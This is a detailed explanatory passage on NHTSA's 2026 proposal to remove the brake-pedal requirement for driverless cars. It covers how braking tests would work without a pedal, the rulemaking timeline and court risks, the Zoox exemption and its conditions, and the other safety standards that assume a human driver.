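Participants in the research were concerned that a connection that accepts braking commands from test equipment might also accept them from an attacker. One company used a test interface with special hardware and software that its normal vehicles did not have. This avoids putting the connection in every car, but the laboratory then tests a vehicle that differs slightly from the ones on sale.

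Under this arrangement, the manufacturer would also play a larger part in the government's check on its vehicle, because it would supply the input, explain the signals and perhaps provide the equipment. NHTSA could require the manufacturer to finalize its specifications before certification, so that it could not change them after a poor result. Passing the agency's procedure would still not prove compliance. NHTSA already warns manufacturers in its laboratory procedure for No. 135 that running only the tests described there does not necessarily guarantee compliance.

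### Testing a car that will not drive with a fault

Several tests require the tester to disable part of the brake system before the stop. A human driver can ignore the warning light and carry on, but an ADS may keep the car from moving, or may stop it in its own way before it reaches the test speed.

One company in the Virginia Tech trials worked around this by using a radio signal to cut power to the primary brake controller after braking had begun. The secondary system took over in a little less than 0.1 seconds. A car at 100 km/h would travel up to 2.8 metres in that time, a small part of the 168 metres allowed after such a failure. The system needed a reboot after each fault, which slowed the testing.

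The current procedure would not capture the handover to the back-up, because the fault is already present when the driver starts to brake. Cutting the power during the stop tests whether the back-up takes over in time, which matters more in a driverless car. But the result then depends on when the power is cut. In one remotely controlled stop, the operators introduced the fault before braking had properly begun, and the interruption did not show up in the car's speed.

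The 168-metre limit is generous because a car with a fault is expected to brake worse. Some of these vehicles had a complete second brake system, and for them the test mainly confirms that the second system works. Stowe and colleagues report that their discussions with industry and NHTSA raised the question of whether the current list of faults still tests such vehicles well.

### Should the software compensate for hot brakes?

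Brakes can lose friction as they heat up, an effect called fade. To test for it, the driver slows the car 15 times from 120 km/h to 60 km/h, at 45-second intervals, and then immediately makes two full stops from 100 km/h. Cars that cannot comfortably reach 120 km/h start from 80 percent of their top speed.

On the first hot stop, the driver may press the pedal no harder, on average, than in the car's shortest cold stop at full load. The car must achieve at least 60 percent of the deceleration it reached in that cold stop. Because the driver presses no harder than before, a longer stop shows how much the brakes have faded. On the second hot stop, the driver may press with up to 500 newtons. At least one of the two hot stops must be within 89 metres.

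Software could hide the fade. If the test input is a target rate of deceleration, the controller will maintain that rate by raising the brake pressure as friction falls. Shete says the proposal does not settle whether the tester should leave this compensation on or switch it off to examine the brakes themselves.

Whether the software raises the brake pressure can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a car stops in 55 metres with cold brakes. After the 10-metre allowance, it has braked over 45 metres at about 8.6 m/s². Braking at 60 percent of that rate would take 75 metres, so with the allowance added back, the limit for its first hot stop is 85 metres. If heat reduces the friction in its brakes by 45 percent, the car needs about 92 metres at the same brake pressure and fails. If the software raises the pressure by about 82 percent, and the brakes can supply it, the car still stops in 55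 metres and passes easily.

The argument for leaving the compensation on is that passengers will ride with it on, and their safety depends on the actual stopping distance. The argument for switching it off is that compensation uses up the brakes' reserve. A car that already needs nearly all its available pressure in the test has little left for a longer descent or a hotter day, and testers could not tell this from its stopping distance.

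The current test includes two hot stops, which would allow a compromise. NHTSA could hold the brake pressure or actuator force at its cold-stop level for the first stop, which would expose the fade, and let the software brake without that restriction for the second. This would work only if the manufacturer's specifications included a pressure or force that the tester could hold constant, not just a target deceleration.

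The choice of input for the cold test also affects the hot test, because the limit for the first hot stop depends on the cold stopping distance. If the software braked gently and took the full 70 metres to stop with cold brakes, that limit would rise from 85 metres to 110. The separate 89-metre limit would still apply, but the car could meet it on the second stop, with a stronger braking command. A manufacturer would have a reason to specify a mild input unless NHTSA required the strongest one.

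Shete urged companies to comment on signal documentation and fade compensation. Two comments filed on 26 August raise broader objections instead. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, mentions the alternative test procedures only in describing the proposal. It asks NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and set minimum standards and testing requirements for automated vehicles before they operate on public roads. AAMVA does not discuss test inputs either, but if manual brake controls were kept, as it requests, a laboratory could go on measuring force and would depend much less on the manufacturer's signals.

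## Where does the proposal stand, and what must happen before it takes effect?

As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not issued a final rule, the decision that would change the legal text, so new cars still needed a foot-operated brake. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison has reportedly said that final rules for vehicles without manual controls should come soon. Once a final rule is issued, the law normally requires a wait of at least 180 days before a new safety standard takes effect, and opponents can ask a court to overturn it.

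### From White House review to public comment

The draft went first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. OIRA announced on 6 May 2026 that it had received the draft, according to *NHTSA Sends FMVSS Update for ADS NPRM to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules. The blog reported OIRA's approval on 13 June, in *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026). The review took at most about five and a half weeks, well under the 90 days that the governing executive order allows. The brake change had not appeared in the Spring 2025 edition of the government's agenda of planned rules.

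NHTSA announced the proposal on 25 June and published it in the Federal Register the next day. In its press release, the agency said it had "commenced rulemaking". Its social media post, which Transport Topics (2026) reproduced, was easier to misread because it said NHTSA "is updating federal safety standards to drop the manual brake pedal mandate".

Some trade outlets reported the change as if it had already happened. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) opened by saying that the agency "is dropping" the mandate, although it later mentioned that rulemaking had only begun. A week later, J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) wrongly stated that NHTSA had "recently removed the mandate". A manufacturer that relied on this and built cars without brake pedals would have violated the standard. ABC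 News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), published at the end of July, correctly described removing the brake pedal as a possible next step.

The public originally had 31 days to comment, until 27 July. The law firm Varnum asked for more time, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline by 30 days, to 26 August. The transport unions and AAMVA both filed comments that day. AAMVA wants NHTSA to wait until it has settled how passengers and emergency crews would stop a car.

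### What Morrison said about timing

At a recent NHTSA workshop on automated driving, Morrison reportedly said that the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on the text of the final rules, that it could come out before long, and that he hoped it would be in place as soon as possible. His remarks were reported by the technology site IT Home, whose account appears in the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), published on 3 December.

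His remarks do not establish a date for the brake rule. The article says NHTSA has proposed changes to six standards, and the Chinese wording does not make clear whether Morrison meant one final rule or several. In July, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* listed proposals for five of them: gear displays (No. 102), windshield defrosting and wiping (Nos. 103 and 104), tyre placards (No. 110) and brakes (No. 135). The sixth is the lighting standard, No. 108. Brian Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes NHTSA's October draft, which would allow optional cyan lamps to show that the software is driving.

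The brake rule may not be the first of these proposals to take effect. NHTSA published the gear-display proposal and *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), which covers windshields, on 16 March, more than three months before the brake proposal. Both involve simpler changes, and neither requires a new way to test how well a car stops.

AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a running list of federal notices, also suggests that NHTSA has not finished the brake rule. It includes the proposal and the extended comment period but no final rule on No. 135. The list is not exhaustive, so Morrison's description of work still under way is better evidence.

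### How long have other NHTSA rules taken?

Recent NHTSA rulemakings give a rough idea of the possible timetable. On 3 June 2026, the agency published 14 final rules that it had proposed in May 2025, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. These mostly deleted obsolete text. A much larger change to fuel economy standards moved faster. NHTSA proposed it in December 2025, and Morrison signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) on 25 September 2026. The 2022 crash-protection rule for vehicles without manual controls took two years.

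The table applies those intervals to the brake proposal, counting from 26 June 2026. The last column adds the usual minimum delay of 180 days.

| Earlier rulemaking | Time from proposal to final rule | Brake rule at the same pace | In effect with the usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy standards | 9 to 10 months | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| 14 rules deleting obsolete text | About 12 months | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
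| Crash protection without manual controls | 24 months | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 |

At the fastest of these paces, nine months from 16 March, the gear-display and windshield rules would be final in mid-December, which would fit Morrison's "before long". A final brake rule this winter would be unusually quick, but it is possible because automated vehicles are a priority for the agency's leadership and the White House review of the draft was short.

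### What NHTSA could change after reading the comments

NHTSA must consider the comments and, if it issues a final rule, answer the significant ones. It may adopt the proposal as written, revise it or withdraw it. On the day it published the brake proposal, it withdrew a January 2025 proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles.

NHTSA seems unlikely to withdraw the brake proposal, because keeping the pedal requirement would defeat the agency's purpose. Morrison told an interviewer in July that the agency wanted to keep the same performance requirements but "get rid of the design-restricting elements" (Transport Topics, 2026).

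The details could still change. Crowell & Moring says NHTSA particularly wanted comments on removing manual brake controls, defining service brake control and stopping distance, making the warning telltale visible, and dropping the requirement that parking brakes use friction. NHTSA could therefore use the final text to settle the questions about braking signals and test inputs that the proposal leaves largely to manufacturers.

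NHTSA can change the proposal only so much before it must ask for public comment again. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers could have foreseen the changes and commented on them. A clearer definition of stopping distance would easily meet that test, but adding a detailed requirement for a passenger stop button might not, because NHTSA said in the proposal that it was taking no position on how passengers should direct a car to stop.

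To make a larger change, NHTSA could publish a supplemental proposal and take comments on it. According to federal regulations quoted in Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026), an agency may do this when it has substantially changed the original proposal or when considerable time has passed. The article's example is a rule on automatic emergency braking for heavy trucks, which NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator proposed in July 2023. Three years later, they were planning a supplemental proposal instead of a final rule. If NHTSA accepted AAMVA's request to settle passenger and emergency controls first, the brake-pedal rule could face a similar delay.

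### The second White House review

A final rule of this kind normally goes back to OIRA before publication. OIRA can ask for changes, pass on objections from other departments or return the draft to the agency. It publishes a list of the drafts it receives, so a final brake rule on that list would be an early public sign that NHTSA had settled on a text.

The administration has reason to approve the rule. The Department of Transportation's July agenda classifies the amendments for driverless vehicles as deregulatory, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A Trump executive order requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. Sidley notes that deregulatory changes might count towards the ten and so make room for new rules.

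### Why publication would not change the law at once

After OIRA approves the rule, the administrator signs it and sends it to the Federal Register. Signing it does not set the effective date. NHTSA's fuel economy rule, for example, takes effect 60 days after publication, and the version Morrison signed left the date blank.

Safety standards have a longer delay. Under the Vehicle Safety Act (49 U.S.C. 30111(d)), a standard must take effect between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues it, unless the agency finds good cause for a different date and publishes its reasons. A brake rule issued on 4 January 2027 could ordinarily take effect no earlier than 3 July. The changes in the windshield proposal would start about six months after the final rule, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Automated Vehicle Safety Public Meeting* (2026), a summary of federal notices.

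NHTSA would have a reasonable case for making the brake rule effective sooner. The delay is meant to give manufacturers time to redesign their vehicles, and this rule would not force them to redesign any conventional car. Its new requirements on telltales and on-board braking would apply only to cars without manual controls, which companies cannot now sell without an exemption. NHTSA used the good-cause exception for a similar change in February 2022, when it allowed but did not require headlights that dim part of their beam for oncoming traffic. That rule took effect the day it was published.

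The effective date would matter a great deal to Tesla. According to 凤凰网, NHTSA began investigating in September why the company had certified the Cybercab without an exemption, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or exterior mirrors. Tesla had until 30 October to reply, and the outcome was still unknown in early December. Meanwhile, the company had begun offering rides in Dallas and planned to start in Miami on 10 December.

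A new brake rule would not settle that investigation in Tesla's favour. A car must meet the standard in force on the day it is built, so a rule that took effect in July 2027 would not make a Cybercab built in 2026 compliant. Tesla would still need to get an exemption for the earlier cars or argue that they had complied all along.

### Asking NHTSA to reconsider

Anyone who objects to a final rule has 45 days from its publication to ask NHTSA to reconsider it. The request does not suspend the rule unless the agency decides it should. A manufacturer might point out that a test condition makes no sense for its brakes. Opponents could also repeat arguments that NHTSA has already rejected, but these are less likely to succeed.

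NHTSA can change a rule after finalizing it, as it did with the standard on automatic emergency braking for cars. It completed that standard in 2024 and required manufacturers to comply from September 2029. Several months later, it largely denied a petition for reconsideration, as Sidley describes. Under the next administration, it moved to give manufacturers two more years, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A later administration could similarly propose to restore the brake pedal requirement, but it would have to go through the same rulemaking steps.

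### What could go wrong in court?

Anyone harmed by a safety standard can challenge it in a federal court of appeals, normally within 59 days after NHTSA issues it. A timely petition for reconsideration extends that deadline. A lawsuit does not delay the rule unless the court orders a stay. If the challenger wins, the court can cancel the rule, which would restore the foot-brake requirement, or leave the rule in force while NHTSA fixes its reasoning.

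NHTSA must justify removing a safety requirement, just as it must justify adopting one. The Supreme Court established this in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. NHTSA had revoked the rule in 1981, arguing that manufacturers would fit belts that people could simply detach. The Court ruled against the agency, finding that it had failed to consider the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone.

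Opponents of the brake rule could argue that NHTSA has again passed over an obvious alternative, which is to let manufacturers remove the pedal but require another control that a passenger or firefighter could use to stop the car. AAMVA asked for manual controls in its comment, so NHTSA cannot say that nobody raised the issue. Sidley reports that the agency plans to address passenger stops through its defect authority for now and through performance standards later. A court might accept this approach as sensible, but NHTSA would need to explain why manufacturers can remove the pedal before the replacement rules exist.

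NHTSA's explanation is more important because the agency said in 2019 that anyone who removed the brake pedal had to consider the expectation that a driver would use it to avoid obstacles. An agency may change its view, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons. NHTSA's best answer is that the stopping-distance limits remain and that a robotaxi passenger was never supposed to be the driver.

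The new tests could also be challenged under the Vehicle Safety Act, which requires safety standards to be objective. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent NHTSA's airbag standard back to the agency because it described the crash-test dummy too loosely for different testers to get the same results. A test in which the manufacturer supplies the braking input might seem similarly loose. NHTSA can reply that its tests already use some values that manufacturers choose, including maximum rated weight and recommended tyre pressure, but that reply works only if the rule defines exactly what the braking input must represent.

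Opponents of the rule could find it harder to show they have the right to sue than to find a legal argument against it. Manufacturers have often challenged NHTSA's requirements, as Chrysler did, but they have little reason to challenge a rule that gives them more freedom. Consumer groups have a mixed record in court. In 2003, Public Citizen persuaded a court to throw out NHTSA's first rule on tyre-pressure warnings, which let manufacturers choose a system that missed many underinflated tyres. When it challenged the replacement rule, another court dismissed the case in 2008 because the group had not shown that the rule substantially increased the risk to its members.

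A group that challenged the brake rule would face the same difficulty, because it would have to show that cars without pedals put its members at substantially greater risk when few such cars were on the road. A union could point to driving jobs that its members might lose, but the court might ask whether a vehicle safety law protects that interest.

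## How does changing the rule differ from granting an exemption?

A final rule would let any manufacturer build any number of cars without brake pedals while the rule is in force. An exemption gives that permission to one manufacturer for a limited time, usually with a cap on numbers, and NHTSA can attach conditions. In July 2026 the agency allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. That exemption has conditions covering bad weather, unaccompanied children and monthly reports, while the brake proposal has no such conditions.

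### What the statute asks for

NHTSA's powers to change a rule and to grant an exemption both come from the Vehicle Safety Act. Under Section 30111 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA must also consider whether the standard suits the type of vehicle it covers, but it does not have to find that any particular model is safe. The standard then applies to every manufacturer, with no cap on the number of vehicles and no expiry date.

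Section 30113 of the U.S. Code allows temporary exemptions. NHTSA must publish the manufacturer's application and take public comments. It must then find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Act, and that the application meets at least one of four grounds. Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations sets out the detailed procedure, so these are usually called "Part 555 exemptions".

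| Ground | Safety finding | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying would cause substantial economic hardship, and the manufacturer has tried in good faith to comply | None beyond the public-interest finding | No cap on exempt vehicles, but the manufacturer's total output in its latest year must not exceed 10,000 | 3 years |
| The exemption would help to develop or field-test a new safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |
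| The exemption would help to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |
| The standard prevents the sale of a vehicle that is as safe overall as one that complies | Overall safety at least equals that of nonexempt vehicles | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |

The hardship ground has no cap on the number of exempt vehicles, but the applicant has to submit a complete financial statement. Zoox would have trouble showing financial hardship because Amazon owns it. Applicants with automated vehicles have typically relied on at least one of the other three grounds.

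The fourth ground compares whole vehicles, so a car can fall short of a standard on one point if it compensates elsewhere. A robotaxi without windshield wipers may be just as safe if its sensors do not look through the windshield. The safety-feature ground is narrower because it compares the feature itself with the standard it would replace.

The two- or three-year term limits how long the manufacturer can build exempt vehicles, but not how long they can stay on the road. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the terms of the grant apply to each vehicle for its whole life. Each must also carry a permanent label naming or describing the standards the vehicle does not meet.

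A manufacturer can renew an exemption by applying again through the same process. If it files a proper application at least 60 days before the term ends, the old exemption continues until NHTSA decides. Zoox's exemption runs to 31 July 2028, so it would need to file by 1 June 2028 to keep the exemption in force during the review.

### Exemptions for demonstrations

NHTSA has a separate power, in section 30114(a), to exempt vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. It uses this power for automated vehicles through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program. The section sets no cap or fixed term and does not require public comment or a finding of equal safety. NHTSA sends the applicant a letter with its decision and any conditions.

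For years these exemptions went only to imported vehicles, because NHTSA had written its regulations for imports. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that more than 460 imported automated vehicles received them from 2016 through 2025, for over 360 projects in 31 states. That averages little more than one vehicle per project. The restriction to imports put companies that built their prototypes in the United States at a disadvantage, and in April 2025 NHTSA opened the programme to them.

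Since 2015, federal law has also let established carmakers test noncomplying vehicles on public roads without an exemption if they agree not to sell the vehicles afterwards. To qualify, a company must have put certified vehicles on the US market before 4 December 2015. General Motors had done so, but Zoox had not.

### How Zoox got permission to charge fares

Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards instead of first seeking an exemption. In March 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into the technical data and process behind that certification. The agency inspected two of the vehicles, and in December 2024 it sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations.

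Zoox still thought NHTSA could resolve any ambiguity by interpreting the standards. It argued that the agency had already accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were not required. NHTSA's position was that Zoox needed an exemption. The agency had given Google much the same answer in 2016.

Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption in June 2025 and received it in August, the first NHTSA had granted for an American-built automated vehicle. NHTSA announced that, in return, the company had to remove its claims that the vehicles complied with the standards. The exemption covered only the vehicles listed in NHTSA's letter. In granting it, NHTSA also relied on Zoox's assurance that remote assistants would monitor the service.

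Members of the public could now ride, but only for free. Covington explains that the demonstration programme does not allow companies to charge for rides. eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* reported that Zoox had carried about 350,000 passengers by the time of its expansion in March 2026.

The statute does not mention fares, but a commercial taxi service is not among the purposes it lists. Zoox pointed out in its application that NHTSA had recently allowed for "some types of commercial operations" if they did not undermine the purpose of the exemption. A paid trial might have qualified, but a commercial service with thousands of taxis in several cities would be hard to present as a demonstration, so Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption to run one.

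Zoox filed the petition on 22 August 2025, weeks after the demonstration grant. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments in March 2026 and received 120. Covington says that many trade associations and advocacy groups, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the American Foundation for the Blind, supported Zoox. Organised labour and some individuals were critical.

NHTSA announced the grant on 30 July 2026. The decision notice from NHTSA (2026) waives certain requirements in eight standards:

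- windshield defrosting (No. 103)
- windshield wiping (No. 104)
- lamps (No. 108)
- rear visibility (No. 111)
- brakes (No. 135)
- protection of occupants who strike the interior (No. 201)
- window glass (No. 205)
- occupant crash protection (No. 208)

NHTSA used the fourth ground, equal overall safety. It reasoned that the eight standards would prevent Zoox from "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying" a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. The statute mentions only selling. NHTSA has to read that word broadly because Zoox intends to run the vehicles itself and, according to a Reuters report on the grant carried by Carrier Management (2026), may not sell any of them to the public. This reading goes beyond the words of the statute, but it makes practical sense because a fleet operator needs the exemption as much as a dealer does.

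Describing the safety finding to Reuters, Morrison said that the Zoox vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent performance requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to be sure the software would drive properly. His remark suggests that NHTSA was more confident in the vehicle's equipment than in its software's driving, and most of the conditions concern the driving.

### What Zoox has to do in return

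The grant contains one permanent condition that subjects the vehicles to continuing oversight. The details are in a separate document called an operational authorization, which NHTSA can update without reopening the exemption. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's account of the decision, describes the main requirements, and the Reuters report adds a few more:

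- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and they must work from within the United States.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without a companion.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases in advance.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the driving system disengaged.
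- After an incident it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.

NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. It can also order every vehicle to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk, a power that Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch". But NHTSA can end the exemption itself only if it determines that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Act, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person can petition the agency to end the exemption.

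Zoox needed state and local approval as well as federal permission to charge for rides. Vimal (2026), in *Amazon’s Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis*, reported that the company planned to begin in Las Vegas in August. When it received federal permission, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

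### Why earlier applicants had less luck

Before Zoox, only Nuro had won a Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle. It applied in 2018 to build a small electric delivery vehicle with no room for people. NHTSA approved the application in February 2020 on the low-emission ground, for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The vehicle could not exceed 25 miles per hour and therefore came under FMVSS No. 500, the short standard for low-speed vehicles, which does not require a brake pedal. NHTSA waived rules on mirrors, the windshield and the rear-view camera. Later applicants could learn little from the case about how the agency would treat a car that can carry passengers at 75 miles per hour, as Zoox's can.

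In February 2022, General Motors asked for an exemption for the Origin, a six-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals that its subsidiary Cruise planned to operate. NHTSA had still not decided when GM shelved the vehicle 29 months later, in July 2024. GM blamed regulatory uncertainty and also expected a version of its Chevrolet Bolt to cost less. A quicker answer from NHTSA might not have saved the Origin, because California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

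In June 2025 NHTSA announced changes meant to shorten these reviews. It had seldom attached conditions to a Part 555 exemption, and those it did attach stayed fixed for the life of the vehicles. This worked badly for automated driving, where a service might start at low speed in one district and later spread across a city. The agency had to work out conditions for operations the company had not yet planned. The operational authorization instead lets NHTSA approve what the vehicles can do now and add to it later.

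NHTSA also wrote guidance on what an application should contain, to reduce follow-up questions. The statutory steps remain, and CBT News noted at the time that NHTSA would still have to take public comments before deciding. Trade groups including the American Trucking Associations backed the changes, according to Automotive Dive.

Zoox waited just over 11 months for its decision, compared with roughly 15 for Nuro, and fared far better than GM. But one quick grant is weak evidence that the process is now faster, especially because NHTSA already knew the vehicle from its investigation and the demonstration exemption. Even so, the agency took more than six months to ask for comments, and the public file includes Zoox's January 2026 answers to further NHTSA questions.

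On the day the Zoox exemption took effect, NHTSA also published an interim rule that lets the agency extend exemptions to vehicles built before an exemption's effective date, which Part 555 had excluded. This helps a company that starts production before it has permission. It could matter to Tesla, which began building the Cybercab without applying for an exemption.

### How many cars fit under the cap?

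If a company uses its full allowance, it can build:

2,500 vehicles a year × 2 years = 5,000 vehicles

The cap barely constrains Zoox for now. The company had 105 vehicles in July 2026 and would have to build about 48 a week to reach the first year's limit. If it also reached the second year's limit, its fleet would be almost 50 times its present size.

The cap would constrain Waymo, the market leader, more tightly. Waymo's December 2025 recall over how its robotaxis behaved around school buses covered 3,067 vehicles. A company under the cap could not put that many on the road in one year, though it could in two. Waymo's current cars need no exemption because they have manual controls, so it could build them as fast as it could equip them.

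The cap limits new vehicles to 2,500 a year but doesn't limit the size of the fleet. If NHTSA kept renewing the exemption and each robotaxi lasted five years, an operator could eventually run 5 × 2,500 = 12,500 of them. After that, the whole annual allowance would be used to replace worn-out vehicles. A fleet of that size could serve several large cities but not the whole country.

The limits on an exemption may hurt manufacturing before they hurt the taxi service. When Zoox opened its factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025, it said the plant could eventually build 10,000 vehicles a year. A cap of 2,500 a year would leave three quarters of that capacity idle. Zoox would also have to pay for the factory without knowing whether NHTSA would renew the exemption after two years.

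### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can raise the cap, because the statute sets it. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap to 25,000 vehicles a year for each manufacturer and then in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it.

A SELF DRIVE Act introduced in 2026 would go beyond exemptions. According to Covington, it would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and let developers remove manual driving controls. The size of the exemption cap would then matter much less to a company that only wants to leave out the pedals and steering wheel.

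The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would give NHTSA one year to approve or deny an exemption. NHTSA would have met that deadline for Zoox's application with about three weeks to spare, but missed it for GM's by well over a year. A House committee has also approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill with rules for automated trucks, but it does not direct NHTSA to write similar rules for cars.

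After the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson wrote that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled for now. This makes NHTSA's own rulemaking more important. The agency cannot raise the limit of 2,500, but it can amend the standards so that fewer vehicles need an exemption. When it announced the brake proposal, NHTSA said that individual exemptions might no longer be necessary once it finished updating the standards.

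### What NHTSA would give up by changing the rule

When NHTSA grants an exemption, it can attach conditions on how the vehicles are used, such as keeping robotaxis off the road in storms or barring seven-year-olds from riding alone. A brake standard covers only equipment, so it cannot include such conditions. A company that could certify its vehicles under amended standards would not need an exemption, and NHTSA would have no grant to attach those conditions to.

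NHTSA would still receive crash reports. A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, whether or not the vehicle is exempt. The agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on reports about both types of system had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. The agency is drafting a rule to make the reporting requirement permanent.

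The order covers crashes, but Zoox's monthly reports also cover lane departures and traffic citations. Those events are more common than crashes and can reveal a software fault before anyone gets hurt. Baker Donelson says NHTSA wants the information partly to help write a national standard for automated driving. Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If exemptions become unnecessary before then, NHTSA will collect less of this information from new vehicles while it is still writing the standards.

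The agency would also lose leverage. It can suspend Zoox's authorization at its own discretion, but to force a recall of ordinary vehicles it has to show that they have a safety defect or violate a standard, and the manufacturer can contest the finding in court. Many companies recall vehicles without being forced to, as Zoox did in July 2026 when it updated the software on all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. The difference would matter most when a company disagreed with NHTSA and wanted to keep its vehicles on the road.

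That discretion lets NHTSA tighten the conditions after a company has built its fleet, and competitors have to wait for exemptions of their own. Zoox's exemption is not exclusive, and NHTSA is also reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed driverless vehicle, although Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) presented the Zoox grant as picking a winner. But each application takes time and money. Zoox's had appendices running at least to the letter U, including a guide for emergency crews and an owner's manual. Under a rule, a start-up could build to the same published requirements as Zoox, which Amazon owns, without first persuading NHTSA that its vehicle deserved an exemption.

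Exemptions seem better for small fleets. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year hardly limits a company with 105, and NHTSA can learn things about the software from the monthly reports that no brake test would reveal. The case for a rule grows stronger as production approaches the cap. It would be stronger still if NHTSA had a standard for the driving itself, because the agency would then depend less on conditions written for each company.

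Vehicles that Zoox builds under its exemption will remain subject to the grant's terms for life, unless NHTSA modifies those terms. If Zoox later certified new vehicles under amended standards, it could have different obligations for two identical robotaxis built a month apart in the same factory. The brake rule alone would not make this possible, because it would address only one of the eight standards on Zoox's list. Zoox would still need an exemption, with all its conditions, for the other seven.

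## Would this rule alone make a car without manual controls legal?

No, a car must still meet every applicable standard on the day the manufacturer builds it, and the brake standard is only one of about a dozen with requirements that assume a human driver. NHTSA has proposed changes to five others and plans to change several more, including the one that requires mirrors. Tesla says its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, already meets every applicable standard. NHTSA began investigating that claim in September 2026 and had announced no result by early December.

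### The other standards

The last column of the table shows whether NHTSA waived part of the standard for Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no manual controls.

| Standard | Requirement that assumes a driver | NHTSA's change | Status in early December 2026 | Waived for Zoox? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Controls within a belted driver's reach, warnings in the driver's view | No text yet | Announced | No |
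| No. 102, gear display | Display in the driver's view | No display needed | Proposed in March | No |
| Nos. 103 and 104, windshields | Defroster and wipers | Standards would not apply | Proposed in March | Yes |
| No. 108, lighting | Turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back | Optional cyan lamps | Proposed in October | Yes |
| No. 110, tyre placard | Placard on the driver's side | Left side instead | Proposed in April | No |
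| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rear camera image | No text yet | Announced | Yes |
| No. 126, stability control | Test that turns the steering wheel | No text yet | Announced | No |
| No. 135, brakes | Foot brake and parking brake control | Neither needed | Proposed in June | Yes |
| Nos. 201 and 208, crash protection | Sun visors and warning labels | No text yet | Announced | Yes |
| No. 205, window glass | Clear glass where a driver looks out | None announced | None | Yes |

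The gear display is the simplest case. It helps keep drivers from mistaking reverse for drive and causing a crash, but in a robotaxi the software does the shifting. NHTSA wants to let manufacturers leave the display out of these vehicles as soon as it publishes a final rule, because they don't need time to prepare for the change.

NHTSA wants the same for the tyre placard, a label with information about the car's tyres. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would let a manufacturer put the placard on the left if the car has no driver's side, or ask the agency to approve another place. Comments on the two proposals closed on 15 April and 1 May. NHTSA did not class either as a significant rule, so neither went through the White House review that the brake proposal did.

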